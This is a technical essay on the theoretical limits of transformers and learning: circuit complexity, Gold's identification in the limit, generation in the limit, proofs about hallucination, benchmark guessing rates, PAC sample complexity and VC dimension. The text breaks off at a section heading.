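Researchers now make similar arguments about the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer updates all the lists in parallel, partly through *attention*, which takes weighted averages across tokens. After the last layer, the model produces one new token.

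Five cups stand in a row with a different object under each, and the cups are then moved according to a long list of shuffles, such as "swap cups 2 and 5" or "move every cup one place to the right". The task is to name the object under the cup that ends up first in the row. A person would update the arrangement after each shuffle, so 1,000 shuffles would take 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. A transformer with 80 layers has only 80 stages of computation, however long the list is.

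Computer scientists describe such shallow computation with the class TC⁰. It contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose size grows only polynomially with the input length n, for instance as n² or n³. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and may have any number of inputs. Even these circuits can multiply and sort numbers.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why a transformer that answers in one pass stays inside this class. A small circuit of constant depth can compute each layer, using majority gates for the averages, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the depth constant. The proof assumes that the number of layers doesn't grow with the input and that each number has on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, or roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. With a constant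 number of bits, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits lack majority gates and can't determine which of two symbols is more common. Attention in real models uses a smooth weighting called softmax, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a theorem that TC⁰ circuits can approximate it extremely closely.

If the cup problem were in TC⁰, everything in NC¹ would be too. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates solve in depth proportional to log n. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody had proved it when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026. The impossibility therefore holds only if NC¹ is in fact larger. It also depends on having five cups, because a known shortcut puts the problem in TC⁰ when there are four or fewer.

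*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) avoids the unproved assumption. It shows that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if the product of its number of attention heads, the length of its lists and its bits of precision is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the input length in tokens. But the result doesn't apply to real systems, because the inputs would have to be far too long. For one layer the limit is n^(1/16), so if the product is 100,000, the theorem applies only to inputs of at least 10^80 tokens. With more layers, the inputs must be even longer.

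### How long a list fits into 80 layers

A theorem about inputs of unlimited length may not matter for the inputs people use. The cup problem has a shortcut, because two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that some transformer with d layers can handle any list of up to about 2^((d−9)/4) shuffles. That is about 54 shuffles with 32 layers and about 220,000 with 80. The same result covers every task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states.

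To test whether training finds such solutions, they also trained transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects and measured the longest sequence on which each model stayed at least 95% accurate. This length doubled with every 4.8 additional layers, close to the four layers per doubling in the theoretical construction. Doubling the model's width added only about seven shuffles. The fitted trend gives a length of about 310 at 24 layers. If the trend for width continued, a six-layer model would need a width of more than 500 trillion numbers to match that.

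### Writing out the steps

Language models can also write intermediate steps before they answer, called *chain of thought*. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so each one adds a full pass to the chain of dependent operations. To track the cups, the model can write their arrangement after each shuffle. It then only has to look up the last arrangement and the next shuffle, and 1,000 shuffles take about 1,000 tokens.

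In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that with polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In their proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it has just written and the direction it moves.

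The transformer can't store the tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up the machine's previous moves to find that position, then retrieves the symbol the machine last wrote there. A fixed number of layers can do this, so t tokens are enough to simulate t steps of the machine. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run polynomially many passes of a transformer in polynomial time, so a transformer limited to that many passes can't solve anything outside P.

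The construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes how layers rescale their numbers. Later proofs depend less on such details. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, even at constant precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that transformers with softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine given unlimited steps.

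A polynomial number of steps can still be impractical. A procedure that takes n³ steps on an input of 10,000 tokens has to write a trillion tokens. A very short chain adds little, because a transformer with about log n steps is still inside TC⁰. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a minimum number of steps for deciding whether a set of one-way links leads from one point to another. If each attention head can look at only one token at a time, the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

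### Repeating layers instead of writing

A *looped* transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, which adds depth without producing extra tokens. *Padding* adds blank tokens as working space. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) establishes what looping and padding can compute together, and *Looped Transformers*, a survey from November 2026, stresses that padding alone does not take a model beyond TC⁰. The table compares these options, assuming numbers have on the order of log n bits.

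| How the transformer runs on an input of length n | What it can solve |
| --- | --- |
| One pass, fixed number of layers | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| One pass with polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |
| About log n written steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Layers repeated about log n times | The cup problem at any length |
| About n written steps | The cup problem at any length |
| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly P |

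With padding, about log n repetitions are also enough to determine whether a route exists between two points, because each repetition doubles the length of the routes the model has checked. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 80 layers can handle about a billion points, but their construction needs a blank token for every triple of points, or about 10^27 tokens. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) extends the method to grammars with nested phrases, such as those of programming languages, but looping and padding brought only modest gains in its experiments.

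Repeating layers a few times probably can't replace long chains in general. The shortcut for the cups works because any two shuffles combine into one of only 120 possible shuffles. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut when each step applies an arbitrary function to a large store of data. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes it as an open conjecture that the depth needed to compose functions generally grows in proportion to their number.

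### What a change of design can lift

A proof that a design can't represent an answer applies only to that design, used in a particular way. Minsky and Papert's theorem on parity assumes one trained layer and units with few connections, and a network with one more layer can compute exclusive-or, which is parity on two inputs. The TC⁰ result assumes that a transformer answers in a single pass, as when it has to label a message immediately, so it doesn't apply when the same model can write several pages first. Anyone who cites such a proof against AI in general also has to show that no practical change of design would get around it.

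Some limits apply to every system, whatever its design. No computer program can solve the halting problem, and if a problem has no polynomial-time solution, a system can't solve it by writing out polynomially many steps.

Removing a limit on representation can also leave a harder problem unsolved, such as how to train the system. Researchers in the early 1960s knew that a network with a second layer could represent exclusive-or, but an effective way to train such networks did not become widely known for about 25 years. A forecaster in 1962 who considered only what networks could represent would have expected progress much too soon.

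## Do the examples determine the answer? Identification and generation in the limit

Even if a network is large enough to represent the right rule, the examples may fit another rule just as well, as with the spam filter whose users never confirm good mail. Gold studied this problem for languages in 1967. Children mostly hear sentences that belong to their language and are rarely told which ones don't. Language models likewise train mostly on sentences that belong to the language, with few marked as wrong.

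### Gold's model

A *language* is any set of strings of symbols, such as all grammatical English sentences. The learner knows a family of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the target and presents its strings one at a time. The adversary may use any order and repeat strings, but every string in the target must eventually appear. After each string, the learner names a candidate and gets no feedback on whether the guess is right. If from some point on it always names the same correct candidate, it has *identified the target in the limit*. To identify the whole family, it must do this for every target and every order of presentation.

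The model is generous to the learner in most ways. It sets no limit on examples, memory or computation, and the learner doesn't have to know when it has succeeded. Even so, Gold found very simple families that no learner can identify. One of them uses only the letter a:

- L₁ = {a}
- L₂ = {a, aa}
- L₃ = {a, aa, aaa}, and so on for every whole number
- L∞, which contains every string of a's

Without L∞, the family is easy to identify. The learner guesses the language whose longest string is the longest it has seen so far. If the target is L₅, this guess stays correct once aaaaa has appeared. The following argument shows that adding L∞ makes identification impossible.

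1. Suppose some learner identifies every language in the family.
2. The adversary presents a again and again. If this went on forever it would be a proper presentation of L₁, so the learner must name L₁ at some point.
3. The adversary then switches to aa and repeats it. The stream could now be a presentation of L₂, so the learner must eventually name L₂.
4. The adversary moves on to aaa until the learner names L₃, then to aaaa, and never stops.
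5. The finished stream contains every string of a's, so it is a proper presentation of L∞. But the learner has named L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on without end, so it never settled on L∞. This contradicts the first step.

A learner could avoid this trap by switching its guess to L∞ after seeing 1,000 different strings. It would then fail on L₁₀₀₀, because every string of L₁₀₀₀ also belongs to L∞ and nothing in the stream would ever contradict the guess.

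Gold's general theorem applies to any family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Two such families are the regular languages, which a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise, and the context-free languages, whose grammars allow phrases nested inside phrases. More computing power doesn't help, because the stream never contains the missing information.

### Angluin's tell-tale sets

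In 1980 Dana Angluin found exactly which families a learner can identify. A *tell-tale* for a language is a finite set of its strings such that no other candidate contained in the language includes them all. Once these strings have appeared, the learner can name the language without risking a guess that is too large. A family is identifiable exactly when every language in it has a tell-tale and some procedure can list the tell-tales.

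For L₅, the single string aaaaa is a tell-tale. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings has a longest member. If that member has 40 letters, for example, L₄₀ contains the whole set.

The number of candidates matters less than how they overlap. The infinite family L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on is identifiable, but adding one more language can make it unidentifiable. Every finite family is identifiable, but even with two candidates there may be no bound on how long the learner takes to reach the right answer. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a language with all strings and one with only the strings of even length. The learner can guess "even" and switch when it sees a string of odd length, but the adversary can withhold that string for arbitrarily long.

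### The argument for innate grammar

Noam Chomsky had already argued that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from what they hear. Gold's theorem seemed to put this argument in mathematical form. Human languages appear to need grammars at least as rich as context-free ones, and no single learner can identify every context-free language from correct sentences alone. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents' approval depended on whether a child's statement was true and little on its grammar. Since children do learn to speak, many linguists concluded that they must be born with a restricted set of possible grammars. Kenneth Wexler and Peter Culicover built a detailed theory on this idea in 1980.

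If Gold's assumptions hold, some restriction is necessary, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is specific to language. A general preference for short descriptions, or a limit on memory, also restricts what a learner can conclude. Gold was cautious about this and listed other explanations, including corrections that researchers had failed to notice and regularities in the order in which children hear sentences.

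Gold also proved that a learner can identify any context-free language if someone labels strings as grammatical or ungrammatical, so corrections would make a great difference. Researchers disagree about whether children get enough of them. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark found in 2003 that parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in correct form, but Gary Marcus had argued in 1993 that such feedback is too inconsistent for children to depend on.

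In a 1969 thesis, James Horning instead assumed that sentences arrive at random, with probabilities that depend on the grammar, so the absence of a sentence becomes evidence. Suppose that under L∞ the string of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ. Each draw then has a 7/8 chance of being at most three letters long, so the chance of seeing nothing longer in 100 draws is (7/8)^100, or less than two in a million. A learner that sees only these short strings in 100 draws can reasonably prefer L₃. Horning showed that a learner using this kind of inference can identify context-free grammars with probabilities attached to their rules.

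Random sampling isn't enough by itself, though. Horning's learner also knows in advance which probabilities go with which grammar. As Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) recount in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Angluin proved in 1988 that without such knowledge, every learner for an unidentifiable family will, for some target and some distribution, have at least a one-in-three chance of failing to settle on the right answer. A sample of 100 draws with no long strings is little evidence that the language has none if long strings could be arbitrarily rare.

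In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi relaxed the goal from naming the grammar to predicting what comes next. Their learner uses Solomonoff's method. If some program could generate the speech that a child hears, the learner's total expected error is finite, so its average error per word shrinks towards zero. The learner may never rule out a rival grammar that differs in one sentence out of a billion, but no listener would notice the difference. The result shows that correct sentences carry enough information to learn from, but it leaves open whether a child could extract that information, because no computer can run Solomonoff's method.

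This reply seems the most convincing of the three, because a speaker's grammar doesn't need to match everyone else's in every conceivable sentence. Language models have strengthened it by learning to write grammatical English from text that is nearly all positive examples, with no grammar built in. They are trained on far more language than any child hears, so they don't settle how children learn, but it is no longer plausible that learning a language from positive examples requires innate grammar.

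### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary, but their learner outputs one string after each example instead of naming a language. It *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the stream. Every candidate language must be infinite, since a learner would run out of new strings in a finite one like L₅.

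Gold's family therefore can't be used, but *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses a similar one made of whole numbers. One candidate contains all whole numbers, including negative ones. Each of the others contains every number from some starting point upwards, such as −40, −39, −38 and so on. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a smallest member and fits inside the candidate that starts there. So no learner can identify this family. But a learner can easily generate from it by outputting a number one larger than the largest it has seen so far. This works from the first example on, even though the learner never finds out where the target starts.

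The theorem is that generation in the limit is possible for every countable family of languages, meaning any family whose members we can list as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The regular languages form such a family, and so do the context-free languages. The learner must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language in the list, but it can't ask whether a string belongs to the target language.

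Choosing the earliest candidate in the list that fits all the examples fails when a candidate that is too large comes before the target, because the examples never contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by using what they call *critical* languages. A candidate is critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits them. After t examples, the learner looks at the first t candidates, takes the last critical one and outputs an unseen string from it. Three facts guarantee that, from some point on, every output belongs to the target.

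1. Any candidate listed before the target that doesn't contain all of it lacks at least one of its strings. That string will appear and eliminate the candidate. There are only finitely many such candidates, so the target eventually becomes critical and stays so.
2. Each critical language lies inside all earlier critical ones, by definition.
3. Once the learner has got far enough down the list to include the target, the last critical language is therefore either the target or a part of it. Any string from it is valid.

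Suppose candidate n contains the multiples of n, the target is the multiples of 4, and the stream begins 12, 8, 4, 16. After the first example, the learner considers only candidate 1 and outputs 1, which is wrong. After the second, it outputs 2, because candidate 2 also fits the examples. Candidate 3 doesn't fit, because 8 is not a multiple of 3. After the fourth example, the learner also considers candidate 4, which is critical, so it outputs 20 and makes no further mistakes.

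Generation is easier than identification because a generator can guess a language smaller than the target, contained within it, and still produce only valid strings. Gold's learner has to identify the target exactly, while a generator can switch to smaller and smaller languages when the examples leave the target uncertain. A computer cannot always determine whether one language lies inside another, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare larger and larger finite portions of the languages instead.

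Their theorem doesn't give the number of examples needed, and an adversary can delay the first run of correct answers for as long as it likes. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a learner whose waiting time doesn't depend on the order of the examples. It goes through the list of candidate languages and keeps the overlap of those that fit the examples, skipping any that would make the overlap finite. If the target is in position z, the learner succeeds after max(z, m + 1) different examples, where m is the size of the largest finite overlap between the target and any selection of earlier candidates. But the learner needs information about which overlaps are finite. They prove that no learner can guarantee such a waiting time just by checking whether individual strings belong to each candidate, even with only two candidates. Also,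 z could be enormous for a language as complicated as English.

### Losing breadth

A learner that switches to smaller languages can miss much of the target. In the example with multiples of 4, the stream could have begun with a long run of multiples of 24. The learner would then have produced only multiples of 24 for a while, which are all valid but make up only a sixth of the target. In other families of languages, the part of the target that the learner uses may keep shrinking forever.

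Gold's trick, applied again to the whole numbers, shows why this is hard to avoid. The learner now outputs a set, which should eventually be exactly the unseen part of the target. The adversary presents 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The target could be the numbers from 0 upwards, so the learner must at some point include all the unseen ones and nothing below 0. The adversary then presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner includes nothing below −1, then presents −2, and so on. In the end every whole number appears, so the target was all of them, but the learner left out infinitely many again and again.

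In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. A learner can eventually produce all of the target's unseen strings and no invalid ones only if it could also have identified the family. Allowing it to miss finitely many strings helps for some families but not for the regular languages. Charikar and Pabbaraju find a family of regular languages for which full coverage is impossible even if the learner can make finitely many errors after its examples stop. Kalavasis and colleagues show in their earlier paper that labelled examples of invalid strings remove the conflict.

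These results are often summarised as "a language model with breadth must hallucinate", where to *hallucinate* is to produce something plausible but false. The theorem is less alarming than this summary suggests, because breadth here means being able to produce every valid string, or all but finitely many. A model could leave out infinitely many true sentences that nobody would ever want and still be extremely useful. Later work therefore measures *density*, the fraction of the target that the learner covers. For example, a learner that outputs only the even numbers when the target is all positive whole numbers has a density of one half. Density requirements have proved easier to meet than full breadth.

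### Learning with little memory

The learners described so far can consult every example they have seen. People can't, and neither can a trained model, whose weights keep only part of the training text. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) shows that generation is still possible even if the learner remembers nothing and reacts only to the current example. The result requires the learner to output an infinite set instead of a single string, and the adversary to repeat each string only finitely often. Without the limit on repetition, the adversary could keep repeating one example that leads to a mistake.

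Coverage suffers much more. A learner without memory can't guarantee any positive density for infinite families in general. With k candidates, the best density it can guarantee is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose half (rounded down) of k − 1 objects, which is 1/6 for five candidates and 1/252 for eleven. Remembering the last million examples doesn't improve the guarantee, because the adversary can separate informative examples with more than a million useless ones. Keeping a few well-chosen examples does improve it. For eleven candidates, keeping three raises the guarantee from 1/252 to 1/35, and keeping nine lets the learner cover the entire target.

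*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) measures memory in bits instead. It gives a learner for regular languages that a machine with a limited number of states can recognise. The learner needs only polynomially many bits and eventually misses at most a bounded number of the target's strings.

Identifying a language depends much more on perfect recall than generating valid text does. A learner that remembers only its last guess can fail to identify the target even with just three candidate languages, although Kleinberg and colleagues show that for any finite family it can reach a language that differs from the target in finitely many strings. These results don't establish how much memory a model would need for English at a useful level of coverage.

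### Proofs that language models must make errors

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner makes only finitely many errors. A proof that every language model must keep making errors therefore has to require more than valid output. Full breadth is one such requirement. Of two other well-known proofs, one requires a correct answer to every question, and the other requires answers that resemble the training text.

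Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli made the first kind of argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They list all models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and separately list all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question i as one that none of the first i models would give. The tenth model is therefore wrong on question 10 and every later question, and every other model also makes infinitely many errors. A computer could work out these correct answers by running the models, so the argument doesn't depend on questions, like the halting problem, that no program can answer.

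This is close to Legg's proof that every predictor fails on some sequence, and it has the same weakness. The construction chooses the correct answers to contradict the models, so those answers have nothing to do with subjects like chemistry or history. Even "I don't know" counts as an error, because the correct answer is chosen to differ from whatever the model outputs. The theorem also applies to encyclopedias, and to people if a computer could simulate them. It gives no error rate for any finite set of questions, and a system could always answer such a set from a stored table.

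*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, is more informative because it connects errors to the data. It extends a 2024 result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala about *calibrated* models, whose probabilities match how often things are true or occur in the training text. The result concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as people's birthdays, where knowing a million of them doesn't help anyone work out another.

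Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of those mentions are of someone whose birthday appears only once. We can use this to estimate how many new questions will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text. If the mentions are in random order, each is equally likely to come last. The last one introduces a new person exactly when that person's birthday appears only once, so the chance of this is 20%. If questions come in the same proportions as the mentions, about 20% of them will therefore be about people whose birthdays the model has never read. A model that names a date each time will get nearly all of those wrong.

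Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about this large, with corrections that become small when there is enough data. A larger network or a better training method doesn't help, because the examples don't determine the answers.

But the bound doesn't apply to a model that declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as an error, and they reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of facts and a calculator, and declines all others. Such a program is not calibrated in their sense, since people rarely write "I don't know" in the kind of text that models train on. The bound therefore applies mainly to *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in how to answer.

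Kalai and colleagues argue that finished products still guess because of how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

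### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the second kind of scoring in its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

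The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

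A model with a high rate can still make few errors, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. The table gives approximate figures per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% |
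| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses at a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. It also has the highest net score of any model because it gets so many questions right.

The low rates show that developers can build capable models that usually decline to answer when they don't know, so the exemption in Kalai and colleagues' theorem matters in practice. No theorem implies that a model must guess half the time. The rate can also vary with effort for the same model, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort instead of 11%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%.

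These figures don't refute any of the theorems, however. Xu and colleagues' proof is about an infinite list of questions, so a model could answer all 6,000 of the benchmark's questions correctly without contradicting it. The trade-off with breadth concerns what happens after unlimited examples from an infinite language. To test Kalai and colleagues' bound, researchers would need base models, questions in the same proportions as the training text, and a count of the facts that appear only once in that text, none of which the benchmark has. The benchmark also counts every wrong answer as a guess, although some may come from errors in the training text or from facts that the model has confused.

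A weaker pessimistic claim still holds. If a fact has no pattern behind it and never appeared in training, a model without outside help can only decline to answer or give an answer that is probably wrong, however large it is. Gemini 4 Argon avoids most wrong answers, but it still answers only about half the questions correctly. How serious this limit is depends on how much of a job consists of recalling such facts and whether the system may look them up.

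## How many examples are enough?

Gold's learner can take as long as it needs, but it has to end up exactly right. Real learners have a limited number of examples and can usually tolerate some mistakes. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed a standard that suits them, now known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

PAC (probably approximately correct) learning requires a learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. The error is the chance of mislabeling a new case from the same distribution as the examples. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for unlucky samples. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some number m of independent examples must be enough to do this, and the same m must work for every target in the class and every data distribution. The smallest such m is the sample complexity.

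Valiant's example of a jar of marbles shows why it helps to tolerate some error. Suppose the jar holds 50 kinds of marble in unknown proportions. No fixed number of draws guarantees finding every kind, since one kind could be arbitrarily rare. But whatever the proportions, about 10,900 draws are enough to find, with 99% probability, kinds that make up at least 99% of the marbles. Any kinds still missing matter little because they are rarely drawn.

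### Counting the filters

For a finite class, a short argument gives a sufficient number of examples. The spam filter example has 20 suspicious words and 2^20 possible filters. Suppose one of these filters is perfect.

1. Call a filter bad if its error is above ε. It labels a random message correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels m independent messages correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
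2. If the class H has |H| filters, the probability that any bad one fits all m messages is below |H|e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ when m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many messages, every filter that still fits is probably good, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. For 1% error and 99% confidence, the formula gives (13.9 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 1,850 messages. A list of 1,000 words allows 2^1000 filters, but the learner still needs only about 70,000 messages, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of the number of filters.

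If users sometimes mislabel mail, no filter fits every label, and the learner can only come close to the best filter in the class. A similar argument shows that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² messages are enough for this. To get within one percentage point of the best of the 2^20 filters, about 380,000 messages are enough. Noise increases the number needed because the learner can no longer reject a filter after one mistake and has to estimate error rates precisely.

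### VC dimension

Counting hypotheses gives no bound for an infinite class, but some infinite classes are easy to learn. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use the example of learning which men have a "medium build", defined by a range of weights and a range of heights. The hypotheses are the infinitely many rectangles on a chart of weight against height. The learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. Its errors all fall in four strips along the inside edges of the true rectangle, and (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the total error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1% error and 99% confidence, that is about 2,400 examples.

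The *VC dimension* explains why this works. It is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Consider half-planes, where a hypothesis is a straight line with "spam" on one side and "good" on the other. Three points that don't lie on a line have eight possible labelings, and some line produces each of them. Four points always have a labeling that no line produces:

- If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three.
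- If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can put one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. This is the exclusive-or problem that defeated the single threshold unit.
- If three of the points lie on one line, no half-plane can contain the outer two and leave out the middle one.

Half-planes have VC dimension 3, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|. Convex polygons with any number of sides have infinite VC dimension, because for any finite set of points on a circle, a polygon can contain any chosen subset and exclude the rest.

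Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in this distribution-free sense exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Any learner whose hypothesis comes from the class and fits all the examples then needs no more than the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples when ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. Every learner also needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, by an older bound.

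For half-planes at 1% error and 99% confidence, these results put the number of examples needed between 456 and about 24,800. Part of the gap comes from an extra logarithm in the upper bound. Hanneke (2015) removed it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, using a learner that takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. The upper and lower bounds now differ only by a constant factor, and both are proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. With noisy labels, ε² replaces ε in both bounds. No vote is needed in that case, because choosing the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the training data achieves the optimal rate, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

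### What the lower bound rules out

In their proof, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues construct a distribution that is hard to learn from. For example, suppose 92% of the mail in a mailbox comes from one trusted colleague and the other 8% comes from 1,000 strangers who write equally often. Each stranger sends only spam or only good mail, and nothing in the messages indicates which. The class contains every way of dividing the 1,001 senders into spammers and others, so its VC dimension is 1,001.

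For 1% error the lower bound is 1,000/0.32, or 3,125 messages. Only about 250 of those come from strangers, so the learner has seen no messages from at least 750 or so of the 1,000 strangers. It guesses on those, gets about half wrong, and ends up with an error of roughly 3%. Getting down to 1% takes about 17,000 messages. More computation wouldn't help, because the messages the learner has seen contain no information about the other senders.

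The proof treats the strangers' labels as coin tosses, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. If most spammers used similar addresses, a learner biased towards such patterns could succeed with far fewer messages. The lower bound therefore means that some distribution and some target are this hard for a learner whose only prior knowledge is the class itself. A forecast about AI based on this bound needs an argument that the real task resembles the mailbox of strangers.

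### A trillion weights

Now suppose a model has 10^12 weights of 16 bits each. The weights take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so the class has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) members, and the natural logarithm of its size is at most about 1.1 × 10^13. Dividing by an error of 1% gives 1.1 × 10^15 examples, or more than a quadrillion. The confidence level barely affects the result, since ln(1/δ) is only 4.6 at 99% confidence.

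*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. For this model that means 20 trillion tokens, but the formula requires about 55 times as many. Tokens from the same document also aren't independent examples, and counting documents instead makes the shortfall much larger.

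The quadrillion is an upper bound. That many examples are enough to ensure that even the worst setting that fits the data is a good one, so a model can learn from fewer without breaking a mathematical barrier. With 20 trillion examples, the same formula guarantees only that the error is at most 55%. Tossing a coin gives an error of 50% on yes-or-no questions, so researchers call such a guarantee *vacuous*. The model's actual error could be 50% or 0.1%.

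An easier way to get a guarantee is to test the finished model. About 26,500 fresh examples are enough to measure its error to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many weights the model has.

The lower bound also requires fewer examples than it may seem to. A network's VC dimension is roughly proportional to its number of weights, and Grigoryan concludes that a network with a billion weights would need an impractical number of examples in the worst case. But if the VC dimension equals the number of weights, the proved minimum for 1% error on a noise-free problem is about three examples per weight, compared with the 20 tokens per weight used in training. If the VC dimension were as large as the number of bits in the weights, the minimum would be 50 examples per weight. Both minimums apply only to the hardest distribution.

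### Networks that fit random labels

The number of weights is a poor guide even when two networks are trained on the same data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The networks in the table were trained without the usual measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, and all of them labeled at least 99.8% of the training images correctly in both conditions.

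| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (built for images) | 1.65 million | 86% | 10% |
| Small AlexNet (built for images) | 1.39 million | 76% | 10% |
| Three plain layers | 1.74 million | 52% | 10% |

The random labels had no pattern to learn, and guessing would get 10% of them right. The networks still memorised them all, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a network also fitted 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

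Within each row, the hypothesis class and the training method are the same, but Inception's gap between training and test accuracy ranges from 14 to 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class has to cover the larger gap, so it can't explain the smaller one. The plain network has slightly more weights than Inception but is far less accurate. The usual measures against overfitting raised Inception's accuracy only from 86% to 89%, so they don't account for the difference.

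It seems that training strongly favors simple functions but still finds complicated ones when nothing simple fits. A popular explanation is that training effectively searches only a small class of simple functions, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this can't be the whole answer. A small class would contain no function that fits random labels, so the training error on those labels would have stayed high.

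### Charging for complexity

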